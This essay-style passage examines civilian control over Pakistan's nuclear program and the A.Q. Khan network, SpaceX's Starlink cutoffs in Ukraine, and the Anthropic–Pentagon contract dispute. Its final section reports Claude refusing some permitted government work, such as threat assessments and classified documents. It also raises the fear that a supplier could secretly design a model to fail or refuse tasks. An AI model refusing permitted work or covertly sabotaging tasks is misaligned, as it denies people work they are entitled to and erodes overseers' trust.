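The army chief's hold on the program grew in July 1993, when Ishaq Khan and the next prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, resigned after a long power struggle. Feroz Khan (2012), who later worked in the program as an officer, writes in *Eating Grass* that they handed responsibility for it to the army chief. Sharif returned to power in 1997 and may have had the same trouble as Bhutto. In July 1999, during fighting with India in Kashmir, President Clinton asked him whether he had ordered the nuclear missile force to prepare for action. According to Bruce Riedel, a White House aide who was present, Sharif said that he had not and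 that he feared for his life at home. Sharif would probably have denied giving the order even if he had given it. General Pervez Musharraf, then army chief, later wrote that Pakistan had no operational nuclear force in 1999. Musharraf overthrew Sharif that October.

### Why nobody restrained Khan

In the early 1970s A.Q. Khan worked for a Dutch engineering firm that helped develop centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. He took designs and suppliers' names back to Pakistan, where almost nobody else had such knowledge. In 1976 Zulfikar Ali Bhutto gave him a laboratory at Kahuta, near Islamabad, separate from the atomic energy commission. *Pakistan's Nuclear Programme and the AQ Khan Proliferation Network*, published by the Indian research group FINS, traces the later exports of nuclear technology to the laboratory's independence in management and procurement.

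Western governments restricted sales of enrichment equipment, so Khan used secret funds to buy parts through front companies and middlemen. One of his Dutch suppliers, Henk Slebos, claimed to have worked with "maybe even 1,000" European companies, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Records published by the National Security Archive show that American officials discovered only in 1978 how quickly Pakistan was moving to build its enrichment plant.

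A normal audit would have created a record of purchases that Pakistan was denying to its allies. In July 1982 an American envoy confronted Zia with evidence that Pakistan had tried to have weapon components made abroad. According to a US State Department cable, Zia replied that he and his advisers knew nothing about it. Ishaq Khan, then finance minister, was at the meeting. Because the government had made its illegal buying a state secret, it had no easy way to notice when A. Q. Khan began selling through the same suppliers and shipping routes. He could order more parts than Pakistan needed and pass on the rest.

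Khan was also famous. Zia had named the laboratory after him in 1981. Joanne Myers of the Carnegie Council, a New York institute, introduced a talk on Gordon Corera's *Shopping for Bombs* (2006) by saying that Pakistanis revered Khan as the "father of the bomb". The atomic energy commission had done much of the work on the weapon itself. *End of AQ Network* (Tahir, 2009) says that security officials were suspicious of him by 1989 and that some governments reportedly ordered inquiries. But they let him carry on until 2001 because they needed his laboratory and contacts, and because the public admired him. In the compliance model, the chances of detection and punishment were both low.

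Khan's position weakened after Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. By then the country had a working arsenal and enough trained engineers to run Kahuta without him. In March 2001, under American pressure, Musharraf removed him from the laboratory and made him a presidential adviser. The sales to Libya continued, because Khan's partners abroad could make and ship most of what Libya had ordered without help from Kahuta.

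### What the network sold

The Khan network operated across three continents for almost two decades, according to IPI, the New York institute that launched a study of it by the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. *Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan aided Iran*, a Christian Science Monitor article on the same study, reports that Iran received centrifuges, designs, components and an "address book" of suppliers. Iran denied that Pakistani scientists had helped it. North Korea received centrifuges and designs while Pakistan was buying North Korean missiles. Libya ordered almost everything it needed for a weapons program, including a bomb design. The journalist William Langewiesche gives the reported price as $100 million.

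In 2002 Iranian exiles revealed an enrichment site in Iran, and international inspectors then found equipment there that resembled Pakistan's. In October 2003 American and European officials stopped a German ship, the *BBC China*, carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons program in December and named Khan's laboratory as its supplier.

The Arms Control Association reports that Khan had written to his Iranian customers, urging them to destroy some facilities and to tell inspectors that their Pakistani contacts were dead. After two months of investigation in Pakistan, Khan confessed on television on February 4, 2004, and said that the government had not authorized his sales. Musharraf pardoned him the next day. He kept Khan under house arrest but did not let foreign investigators question him.

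### Rogue scientist or army business?

Musharraf said Khan had run a private business for money. The sales to Libya fit this account best. Factories in Malaysia and elsewhere made many of the parts, a middleman in Dubai handled much of the trade, and nobody has produced an official order for the sales. Khan had also become far richer than his salary could explain. Soldiers guarded his laboratory, but Musharraf said they were there to keep outsiders away and that Khan controlled security inside.

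In the other account, senior officers knew about the sales and sometimes approved them. Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official, said that Beg warned him in early 1990 that Pakistan might share nuclear technology with Iran if the United States cut off arms supplies. Beg denied it. The government itself bought missiles from North Korea, and it is hard to see how centrifuges could have left a guarded plant for the same country without any officer noticing. In 2008 Khan withdrew his confession and said that the army had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea in 2000. He also supplied a letter, apparently from a North Korean official, that described payments to two senior Pakistani officers. The Washington Post later published the letter, which both officers called a forgery.

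Most of these witnesses had interests to protect. Khan wanted to clear his name, while Musharraf was protecting the army and his alliance with Washington, which needed his help in Afghanistan. In *Closure of the Pakistan-Based A. Q. Khan Network Case*, an article from an Indian defense institute, Mishra (2006) complains that Pakistan closed the case before anyone had established how far state agencies were involved.

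The IISS study did not fully accept either account. Its director, John Chipman, said that Khan had acted both as a government representative and as an independent businessman, in proportions that varied with the circumstances. A hostile columnist in Dawn called this a "laughable and self-serving charade", but the evidence of state involvement does differ by customer. The army very probably knew of at least some of the dealings with North Korea. Some generals may have encouraged the early contacts with Iran, although the evidence for that is mostly testimony. The dealings with Libya appear to have been Khan's own business.

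Under either account, civilians lacked control. If Khan acted alone, the secrecy that kept prime ministers out of the program also hid his sales from the army. If officers approved the sales, they made foreign policy that could have brought sanctions or war on the country. Bhutto's part is uncertain. She visited North Korea in December 1993, during her second term, and later acknowledged buying missile technology there. A biographer claimed that she also carried nuclear data with her, but her party denied it.

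### The command authority of 2000

In February 2000 Musharraf's government created the National Command Authority, a committee of ministers and military chiefs that decides nuclear policy. Its secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division, is a military organization that supervises the laboratories, screens their staff and guards the weapons. Khan and his rivals at the atomic energy commission now had to account to it for their money and purchases. In 2007 Pakistan's foreign ministry told Dawn that even the newly published IISS study acknowledged the new command structure and export controls. No comparable export network has come to light since, though such networks are hard to detect.

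The chairmanship changed with Pakistan's politics. Musharraf first led the authority as a military ruler. In December 2007, two weeks after he gave up command of the army and stayed on as a civilian president, an ordinance formally made the president chairman and the prime minister his deputy. Dawn's *President to head Command Authority* quotes the ordinance as granting "complete command and control" over nuclear research, production and use. Musharraf's elected successor, Asif Ali Zardari, handed the chair to the prime minister in 2009, and a 2010 law made this permanent.

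Lieutenant General Khalid Kidwai ran the Strategic Plans Division from its creation until 2013. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, describes Zardari as only "nominally" at the top of the structure. New civilian leaders had to learn about the program from Kidwai's staff and had no civilian office with comparable expertise to check what they were told.

### What changed in November 2025

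Pakistan's president approved the 27th amendment to the constitution on November 13, 2025, five days after the cabinet approved the bill, according to Chatham House's *Pakistan's 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025). The amendment made the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, Chief of the Defense Forces as well, and abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs, who had coordinated the three services without commanding them. It also created the post of Commander of the National Strategic Command to run the nuclear forces of all three services.

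Under the Gazette of Pakistan's *Constitution (Twenty-seventh Amendment) Act, 2025*, the prime minister appoints this commander from the army on the army chief's recommendation. The *Pakistan Army (Amendment) Act, 2025* sets a three-year term, which the prime minister can renew if the army chief again recommends it. It also bars courts from questioning the appointment and exempts the commander from the ordinary rules for removing a general. The prime minister decides the commander's other terms of service, which might include grounds for dismissal, but neither law lets the prime minister appoint an officer the army chief has not recommended.

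Munir himself is harder to remove. No Pakistani prime minister can relieve him with a single order before his term ends, the way Truman relieved MacArthur. Parliament can dismiss a field marshal only by the procedure for impeaching the president, which takes two-thirds of the members of both houses, while a simple majority of the lower house can bring down a prime minister. A field marshal keeps his rank and his immunity from criminal prosecution for life, but his command ends when his term does.

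In July 2026 Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif, Nawaz's brother, named General Syed Aamer Raza the first strategic commander. Zee News' *After Asim Munir, who is Gen Syed Aamer Raza?* notes that Raza had never served in the Strategic Plans Division or the army's nuclear missile force. Banerji (2026), in *Pakistan Names New Nuclear Command Chief*, attributes the choice partly to Raza's loyalty to Munir during the unrest of 2023. Banerji used to run the Pakistan desk of India's foreign intelligence service, so he is a well-informed but unfriendly observer.

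On August 20 parliament passed two further bills within hours of the cabinet's approval. One gave Munir operational command of all three services. The other, the National Assembly of Pakistan's *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* (2026), gave the strategic commander a seat on the command authority and gave the army chief the seat formerly held by the joint chiefs chairman. The prime minister and four other ministers still outnumber the four officers. But two of those officers must now come from the army, and the strategic commander is appointed on the army chief's recommendation.

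### Civilian or military control

Supporters of the changes have a reasonable military argument. Pakistan fought a four-day conflict with India in May 2025 and has nuclear forces in all three services, but the old chairman could not give those forces orders. The constitution still places the armed forces under the federal government, and the command authority keeps the final decision on nuclear use. The law minister called the August bills technical, according to Arab News' *Pakistan parliament gives chief of defense forces operational command over military* (2026), though opposition members walked out and even an ally of the government objected to how it had introduced them.

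The reforms since 2000 have mainly strengthened the army's control. They dealt with the kind of independence Khan had by putting the laboratories under a military secretariat, and the changes of 2025 and 2026 concentrated power further within the army. JURIST's *Pakistan dispatch* (2025) argues that the amendment only formalized a dominance the military already had. That is largely true of nuclear policy, but writing that dominance into the constitution makes it harder for a later government to reverse. A prime minister who wanted to choose her own strategic commander would now need two-thirds of both houses to change the rule.

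It is hard to tell from outside who has the final say on nuclear use, because the command authority meets in secret and has never had to order an attack. The conflict of May 2025 gave a brief glimpse of how it works. On May 10 the military announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the authority, which many people abroad took as a nuclear warning. Hours later the defense minister, himself a member, said that no meeting had taken place or been scheduled. The conflicting signals may have been deliberate, but the military was the first to announce that the civilian-led body would meet.

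## SpaceX: a private satellite network in wartime

Ukraine's armed forces depend on Starlink, a satellite internet service owned and run by the American company SpaceX. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, has at times decided where a foreign army could use the service. In the autumn of 2026 it slowed down during Russian air attacks, and members of Congress could not establish whether Musk or the White House was responsible. The case differs from Pakistan's, where prime ministers could not direct the nuclear program but the state owned it.

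### Why the operator keeps the switch

Traditional communications satellites stay above one point on the equator, about 36,000 kilometers up. Starlink's satellites orbit at roughly 550 kilometers, which shortens the signal's delay enough for a pilot to steer a drone by live video. Each satellite crosses a user's sky in a few minutes, so SpaceX needs thousands of them, and its software constantly switches users from one to the next. The user's terminal, a small flat antenna, sends a signal to a satellite, which passes it to a ground station, either directly or by laser through other satellites.

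SpaceX's software needs the identity and location of each terminal, so the company can refuse service to one terminal, to every terminal in an area (a practice called geofencing), or to any terminal moving above a certain speed. It can make these changes remotely and without warning the user.

The maker of an artillery shell has no such control after delivery. It can refuse to sell more shells, but the army can still fire the ones it has. A software maker may or may not keep control, depending on where the software runs. The AI developer Anthropic, for example, says it has no access to the models it has deployed on the Pentagon's classified systems.

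### Crimea and Kherson

Musk switched Starlink on over Ukraine on February 26, 2022, two days after Russia invaded and within hours of a public request from a Ukrainian minister. That September, Ukraine sent explosive drone boats toward the Russian fleet in occupied Crimea, but the boats lost their connection and washed ashore. A year later, Walter Isaacson wrote in his biography of Musk that Musk had secretly told his engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometers of the Crimean coast.

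Snopes (2023) reports that Isaacson corrected that version within days. Musk responded that "SpaceX did not deactivate anything," as quoted in TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*. Isaacson then explained that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed coverage reached Crimea, and that Musk had refused their request to enable it. According to KTVZ, Isaacson added that he had mistakenly thought Musk adopted the policy that night, but that Musk now said he had only reaffirmed an earlier one.

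In a correction quoted by The Daily Wire, The Washington Post said that Musk "had already disabled" coverage near Crimea before the attack, while Musk said that SpaceX had never activated it. In both versions, he refused a request and did not cut off an attack in progress. The main evidence for when the policy began is Musk's own word.

In July 2025 Reuters reported a more serious intervention. Three people familiar with the order said that Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to recapture in the autumn of 2022. Deccan Herald's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025) carries the investigation. Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine's Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025) reports that surveillance drones lost their connection and long-range artillery struggled to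 aim. Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022* notes that a Ukrainian official blamed the blackout for a failed attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav, although Ukraine later retook the town.

SpaceX told Reuters that the report was inaccurate but did not identify an error. The evidence for the outage is stronger than the evidence for Musk's order, because soldiers as well as company insiders described the outage. If he gave the order, he went further than he had over Crimea, because he took away a service that troops were already relying on in battle.

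### The bill and the contract

SpaceX and several governments shared the early costs. In September 2022 the company asked the Pentagon to take over the funding, estimating that the service in Ukraine would cost more than $120 million for the rest of the year and nearly $400 million over the next twelve months. CNN published the request in October. SpaceX figures, also reported by CNN, showed that the United States, Poland and other donors had paid at least part of the cost of about 85 percent of the terminals but had paid for only about 30 percent of the connections. After an outcry Musk withdrew the request and said SpaceX would keep paying. Poland still pays for Ukraine's Starlink subscriptions, according to Hindustan Times' *Musk says Trump in charge after Ukraine blames SpaceX's Starshield*.

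In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had a contract with SpaceX for Starlink in Ukraine but kept the terms secret. A separate one-year contract for Starshield, SpaceX's service for governments, took effect on September 1, 2023, and was worth up to $70 million. Primary Ignition's *White House Ordered Starshield Limits for Ukraine, Officials Say* (2026) describes how American agencies order the service through an office of the Space Force. Isaacson wrote that Musk wanted the military to decide how Ukraine used this equipment so that he would not have to.

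A paying customer can write the areas and uses it needs into a contract, and a supplier that refuses them is then in breach. But the name Starshield covers two arrangements. The Pentagon has bought some dedicated satellites, including a spy network, while Starshield communications use the ordinary Starlink network as their backbone, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*. There are hundreds of dedicated Starshield satellites, compared with about 11,000 Starlink satellites launched since 2019, according to ČT24's *Omezení „Hvězdného štítu” Ukrajině odhalilo zranitelnost moderních armád*. So even where the contract gives the Pentagon formal authority over the service in Ukraine, SpaceX still possesses most of the network that provides it.

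### The quarrel of June 2025

Musk was the largest donor to Donald Trump's 2024 campaign and then led the new administration's cost-cutting effort, but the two fell out over a spending bill. On June 5, 2025, Trump wrote that the easiest way to save billions was to end Musk's government subsidies and contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would immediately begin decommissioning Dragon, the only American spacecraft then regularly carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours.

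Trump's officials looked into carrying out his threat. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that the administration had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that it could not cancel most of them, because the Pentagon and NASA needed the work. The Washington Post reported that officials had also asked rival rocket companies how soon their vehicles would be ready.

SpaceX made 165 of the world's roughly 320 orbital launch attempts in 2025. At the end of that year, about two-thirds of all working satellites belonged to Starlink. In April 2025, the Space Force assigned SpaceX 28 of the 54 most demanding military launches it planned to order over five years, with 19 going to United Launch Alliance and 7 to Blue Origin.

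The worldwide launch figure overstates the government's dependence, since most of SpaceX's rockets carry its own satellites and a replacement would not need to match all 165 flights. But a rival with a military contract may not have a rocket ready, so the military figure makes the dependence look smaller than it is. The relevant measure in the compliance model from the first section is how long the government would have to wait for a substitute, and no substitute for Dragon was ready to fly.

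SpaceX also had much to lose, though less than a typical defense contractor. Musk said in June 2025 that the company would take in about $15.5 billion that year. NASA would pay $1.1 billion of that, or 7 percent, a figure that excludes Pentagon payments. The government can also punish SpaceX without canceling a contract, because it licenses the company's launches and radio frequencies. In December 2026, Ukrainian American groups asked the Federal Communications Commission to use such power to block SpaceX's $8 billion purchase of radio spectrum, according to *Ukrainian American Groups Oppose SpaceX Spectrum Buy* (Cole, 2026).

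### Cutting off Russian terminals

American sanctions bar the sale of Starlink to Russia, but Russian forces obtained terminals through other countries. By late 2025 they were mounting them on attack drones, which made the drones harder to jam. Fakti.bg's *The enemy is in a disaster!* points out that SpaceX could not solve this by switching off service in an area, because Ukrainian units were using Starlink along the same front.

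On January 27, 2026, a Russian drone reportedly guided by Starlink hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people. The Insider's *No connection* (2026) reports that by January 31 Starlink was cutting off terminals in Ukraine that moved faster than 90 kilometers an hour, and that on February 2 the Ukrainian government announced a whitelist of registered terminals, with all others to lose service. According to Khimich's *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (2026), Ukraine compiles the list and SpaceX permits or blocks each terminal.

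Russian military bloggers confirmed the disruption. In the following days Ukraine retook more than 200 square kilometers in its most successful offensive since the summer of 2023, though it is unclear how much the blackout contributed. Some Ukrainian units also lost service. One officer wrote that two of her combat positions had no communications (Kent, Vlasova and colleagues, 2026, *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine*).

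Here the arrangement worked as a government would want, with public officials deciding who qualified and the company carrying out the decision. But it also depended on the accuracy of the list, and Khimich reports that a Russian agent was later found to have registered more than 1,000 terminals.

### Who slowed Starshield?

In mid-October 2026 Ukrainian units lost their Starshield connections on fast-moving drones without warning, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026). Mukhina's *Starshield systems are owned and controlled by the US government* (2026) explains that ordinary Starlink already had a limit of about 160 kilometers an hour on drones, so faster ones needed Starshield. The Shahed drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities cruise at about 185 kilometers an hour, so an interceptor that loses its link at 160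 cannot catch them.

According to Meduza's *Starlink service for Ukraine's military fully resumes* (2026), a Ukrainian defense ministry source said on October 15 that the service was fully working again. Another ministry source told Reuters the same day that terminals still worked only at speeds up to 160 kilometers an hour. In a letter to Musk published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026), Senators Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons said the disruption lasted from October 13 to 24.

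The slowdown came days after Trump's envoys told Ukrainian officials that Washington was frustrated by their attacks on Russian oil refineries. Two American officials and a Western one told Reuters that Pentagon leaders had been told from inside the White House that Starshield needed to be slowed for Ukraine. A senior American official said the president had never made such a request, and the White House did not say whether anyone else there had. Ukraine does not use Starlink for its long-range refinery strikes, according to Cybernews' *Who cut Ukraine's Starshield access, disrupting drone defense?*. If the refinery strikes were the motive, the slowdown was a way to pressure Kyiv, since it could not have stopped the strikes directly.

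CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* reported on October 20 that Musk himself had decided to restrict Ukraine's access. On October 14, he had written that the American government owned and controlled Starshield and that the military, and ultimately the president, decided any limits on it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then suggested that SpaceX could impose restrictions under its own terms of service. Musk later acknowledged limiting ordinary Starlink, saying that Ukraine had broken those terms, but Ukraine denied breaking them. Vice President JD Vance hinted that the White House had coordinated with Musk, according to LB.ua's *АР* (2026).

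More than one of these accounts could be true. Musk may have restricted Starlink on his own while officials restricted Starshield, or he may have agreed to a request from someone in the White House. When MacArthur defied Truman, it was clear who was responsible because his name was on the letter. Here, soldiers noticed the effect at once, but the evidence of who caused it is in company records and government messages that outsiders cannot see.

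Congress had trouble obtaining that evidence. Nine lawmakers from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate, but his office replied that the Air Force was better placed to answer their questions, according to the Associated Press's *Pentagon watchdog tells lawmakers it won't investigate Starlink slowdowns to Ukraine* (2026). When Ukraine reported new disruptions on November 12, SpaceX told the Ukrainian defense ministry that it had imposed no restrictions and that the faults were technical, as Portfolio's *Kongatják a vészharangot* (2026) reports.

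Representative Jim Himes, who was due to become chairman of the House Intelligence Committee in January 2027, threatened to withhold money for systems SpaceX was developing. He wrote that his committee could not fund government systems "that the government will not fully control" (IBTimes UK, *Lawmakers Press Elon Musk on Who Ordered Ukraine Starshield Slowdown*, 2026). Himes also argued that running Starshield over a commercial network did not entitle SpaceX to change the service on its own. The contract's terms on this point are still not public. Senator Richard Blumenthal found SpaceX's November 16 reply inadequate and gave the company until January 4, 2027, to produce its records (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Mocks Senate NVIDIA Hearing as 'Fake'*, 2026).

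In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), House members wrote that either a contractor had made life-and-death decisions or the president had restricted an ally's military communications, and that both possibilities troubled them. The two possibilities call for different remedies. If Musk acted alone, the government needs a stronger contract or another supplier. If the White House gave the order, it may well have been lawful, because presidents have wide power over military aid to other countries. But voters and Congress cannot judge an order that nobody admits giving, and using a private operator makes such an order easier to deny.

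### Should the company decide?

Musk defended his conduct over Crimea partly on legal grounds. He said that American sanctions barred SpaceX from providing service there without government approval, and that he would have obeyed a presidential order to switch it on. Export law also worries the company. The United States requires a license to export equipment designed for military use, so a firm that adapts a civilian product to guide weapons risks losing the freedom to sell it abroad.

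He also objected to being drawn into the war. He said that if he had agreed to the Ukrainian request, SpaceX would have been "explicitly complicit in a major act of war" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). The danger to the company was real, since a Russian diplomat warned at the United Nations in October 2022 that commercial satellites used in the war could become targets. SpaceX had offered Ukraine communications in an emergency, which did not commit the company to supporting every attack the army might want to make.

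Senator Jack Reed, then chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, took the opposing view, saying that no private citizen "can have the last word when it comes to U.S. national security" (Fortune). Musk feared that an attack on the fleet could lead to nuclear war, but he had no intelligence service to test that fear and no voters to answer to if he was wrong. Musk's legal argument also supports Reed, because under sanctions law officials decide whether to grant an exception. Isaacson reported that Musk spoke to President Biden's national security adviser and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs about Starlink's use in attacks. Nobody has reported that either official ordered him to extend coverage, so the government seems to have been content to let him decide.

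A firm has the strongest case for deciding how its service is used before an army has come to rely on it. The firm can reasonably refuse a new use and leave the government to look elsewhere. Once troops have planned an operation around the service, a sudden change can kill them, and they have no time to find a substitute. By 2026 Ukraine was taking at least one question about a new use to Washington. President Volodymyr Zelensky said his defense ministry had sought American approval, and more than $1 billion, to use Starlink over Russian territory, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump's Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*.

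### Other networks

Finding another supplier takes years. The closest European equivalent, Eutelsat's OneWeb, has about 650 satellites. Germany has paid for its use in Ukraine, but in spring 2025 Eutelsat had fewer than a thousand terminals there, compared with tens of thousands for Starlink. In December 2024 the European Union signed a contract for its own network, IRIS², which will have about 290 satellites and cost €10.6 billion. The EU does not expect full service before about 2030. Amazon began launching a rival network in 2025. It would give customers an alternative to Musk, but they would still depend on the US government because Amazon is also an American company.

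The slowdown of October 2026 pushed Ukraine to look for its own replacement for Starlink. The Finnish satellite company Iceye announced that it would study an independent Ukrainian communications system with Nokia and the defense ministry, LB.ua reports. Ukraine has also tested its own guidance system, according to ČT24. Ukraine may not need a full copy of Starlink. A modest network that kept headquarters connected and guided some interceptors would reduce the damage from a cutoff, although most front-line units would still depend on SpaceX.

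## Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2025–2026: the contract dispute

In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, after thousands of its employees protested. The Pentagon continued the program with other companies.

When Anthropic and the Pentagon began their dispute in early 2026, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, was already running on classified military systems. Anthropic wanted to keep two limits on the military's use of Claude, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for anything the law allowed. Anthropic brought two lawsuits, winning one in California in August and losing the other in Washington in September. The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which rests largely on facts that neither side contested.

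### From first use to the deadline

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, versions of Claude built for national-security work, through other contractors' platforms. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, note that four American AI companies received contracts of that size that month.

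Anthropic supplied Claude under a usage policy, the contract terms that restrict how customers may use an AI company's models. The military's version was looser than the commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the Pentagon did not object to these limits when it began using Claude Gov.

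In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept an "all lawful uses" clause, which would let the military and its contractors use Claude for anything the law permits. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Starting in December, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft wording. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring such a clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. After that, Michael could hardly give Anthropic an exception without departing from department policy.

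Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. It might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits.

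Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. President Trump announced a government-wide ban on Anthropic's products at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline.

### Why Anthropic kept two limits

Anthropic used "lethal autonomous warfare" to mean using Claude in weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. It argued that Claude could not yet do this reliably and that a mistake could kill American troops or civilians. Language models sometimes produce false or unexpected answers, which are more dangerous when a system acts on them before anyone checks them.

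Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, officials can lawfully look at one person's public posts, but they have never had enough staff to read everyone's and combine them with other records. A model could do that for millions of people. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

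The argument about weapons is mostly technical and would weaken as models became more reliable. The argument about surveillance would probably get stronger, because more capable models would make surveillance more effective. Amodei presented both limits to the Pentagon as conclusions from how the models behave, but Anthropic also said that dropping them would contradict its founding purpose. A military customer should give more weight to a supplier's judgment about defects in its own product than to its view of what privacy law ought to say.

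The two limits mattered only for lawful uses, since the Pentagon's clause did not permit illegal ones. If Congress prohibited mass surveillance by AI, Anthropic's limit on it would become largely redundant. The two sides were therefore arguing about who should decide on uses that the law still allowed but one of them thought dangerous.

### Why the Pentagon refused

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote that military authority belonged to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site).

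The practical argument for this position is that a commander whose base faced an approaching swarm of drones would have no time to telephone a supplier. Michael said in a court declaration that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic denies ever asking for a role in approving operations. The two accounts could describe the same offer, because a company may regard offering an exception as a concession while a commander regards having to request it as asking permission.

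Michael also argued that the limits made Claude useless to the defense industry. In November 2026 he told CNBC that Anthropic's terms prohibited weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), which otherwise favors the government, reports that Anthropic had permitted weapons development. Michael may have been referring to the commercial terms, or he may have overstated the limits.

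Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. That made Anthropic's position closer to that of a contractor declining work than that of a general defying an order. The Pentagon could answer that it had already built Claude into its operations, so it could not switch suppliers immediately.

### Venezuela and Iran

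In its final weeks, the dispute also concerned the use of Claude in a real operation. According to RedState, Anthropic submitted press reports to the appeals court that identified the operation as the January 2026 capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned this use of Claude to a software company that supports the military. He considered the use clearly permitted by the existing contract and cited the executive's remark as one reason for treating Anthropic as a risk.

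The district court found that the government's evidence did not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the task, thought the use wrong or illegal, or had some other concern. Michael did not claim that Anthropic had tried to stop the use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary of the appeals ruling, describes a stronger objection from Anthropic, that a potential operation would violate its terms. If this was the same incident, the two courts understood it differently. Even a mild question could worry a commander who did not know whether the supplier would raise it again during the next operation.

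After the talks collapsed, the Pentagon also used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war, according to a CNBC report that Freedom Bunker cites. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports the military's statement that people made the final decisions, but that statement covers its AI tools in general. If people also made the final decisions when the military used Claude in Iran, that use probably stayed within Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons.

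### Contract, training and access

A company can control a model that the military uses through the contract, the training that shapes what the model refuses, and access to the model after delivery. Much of the argument about a veto confused these three kinds of control.

Anthropic's two limits were contract terms. The district court found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used Claude. A monitoring tool in Claude Gov gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the tool could not block requests. If an officer had used Claude for a prohibited purpose, the company would probably have found out only through a leak. The limits therefore depended on the Pentagon keeping its promises. In the compliance model from the first section, the Pentagon was an agent whose violations almost nobody could detect.

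Training has a more lasting effect, because a model trained to refuse a request will keep refusing it on a military server without its maker's involvement. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to fix the problem. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion article, says the appeals record also describes refusals involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Anthropic trained Claude Gov to handle such material better.

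Neither of Anthropic's two limits prohibited threat assessments or handling classified documents. A model can therefore refuse work that its contract allows, and it may also do work that the contract prohibits. The refusals support the Pentagon's complaint about reliability better than its complaint about a veto, because removing them would have taken more training rather than an "all lawful uses" clause.

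After delivering Claude, Anthropic could not view, alter or shut down the copies on the Pentagon's systems, whereas SpaceX has this kind of access to Starlink. A deployed model stays fixed, so to change anything Anthropic would have had to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers would test before deciding whether to use it.

Michael nevertheless wrote on March 2 that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He repeated the claim in a declaration on March 17, but his declaration a week later discussed only the risk from updates. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government also dropped the claim in the appeals case. Its remaining fear was that Anthropic might secretly design a future version of Claude to fail or to refuse certain tasks.

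That fear is harder to dismiss, because testers can try only the situations they think of, and nobody can yet determine a model's full behavior from its internal structure. But it applies to every supplier of such models. The government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other such model, and said the company differed in that the Pentagon no longer trusted it.

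Anthropic's strongest leverage over the Pentagon was its control of future models. The Pentagon could keep running the version it had tested, but only Anthropic could train the next Claude. Because models improve within months, a military that kept an old version would soon fall behind.

### What the government did

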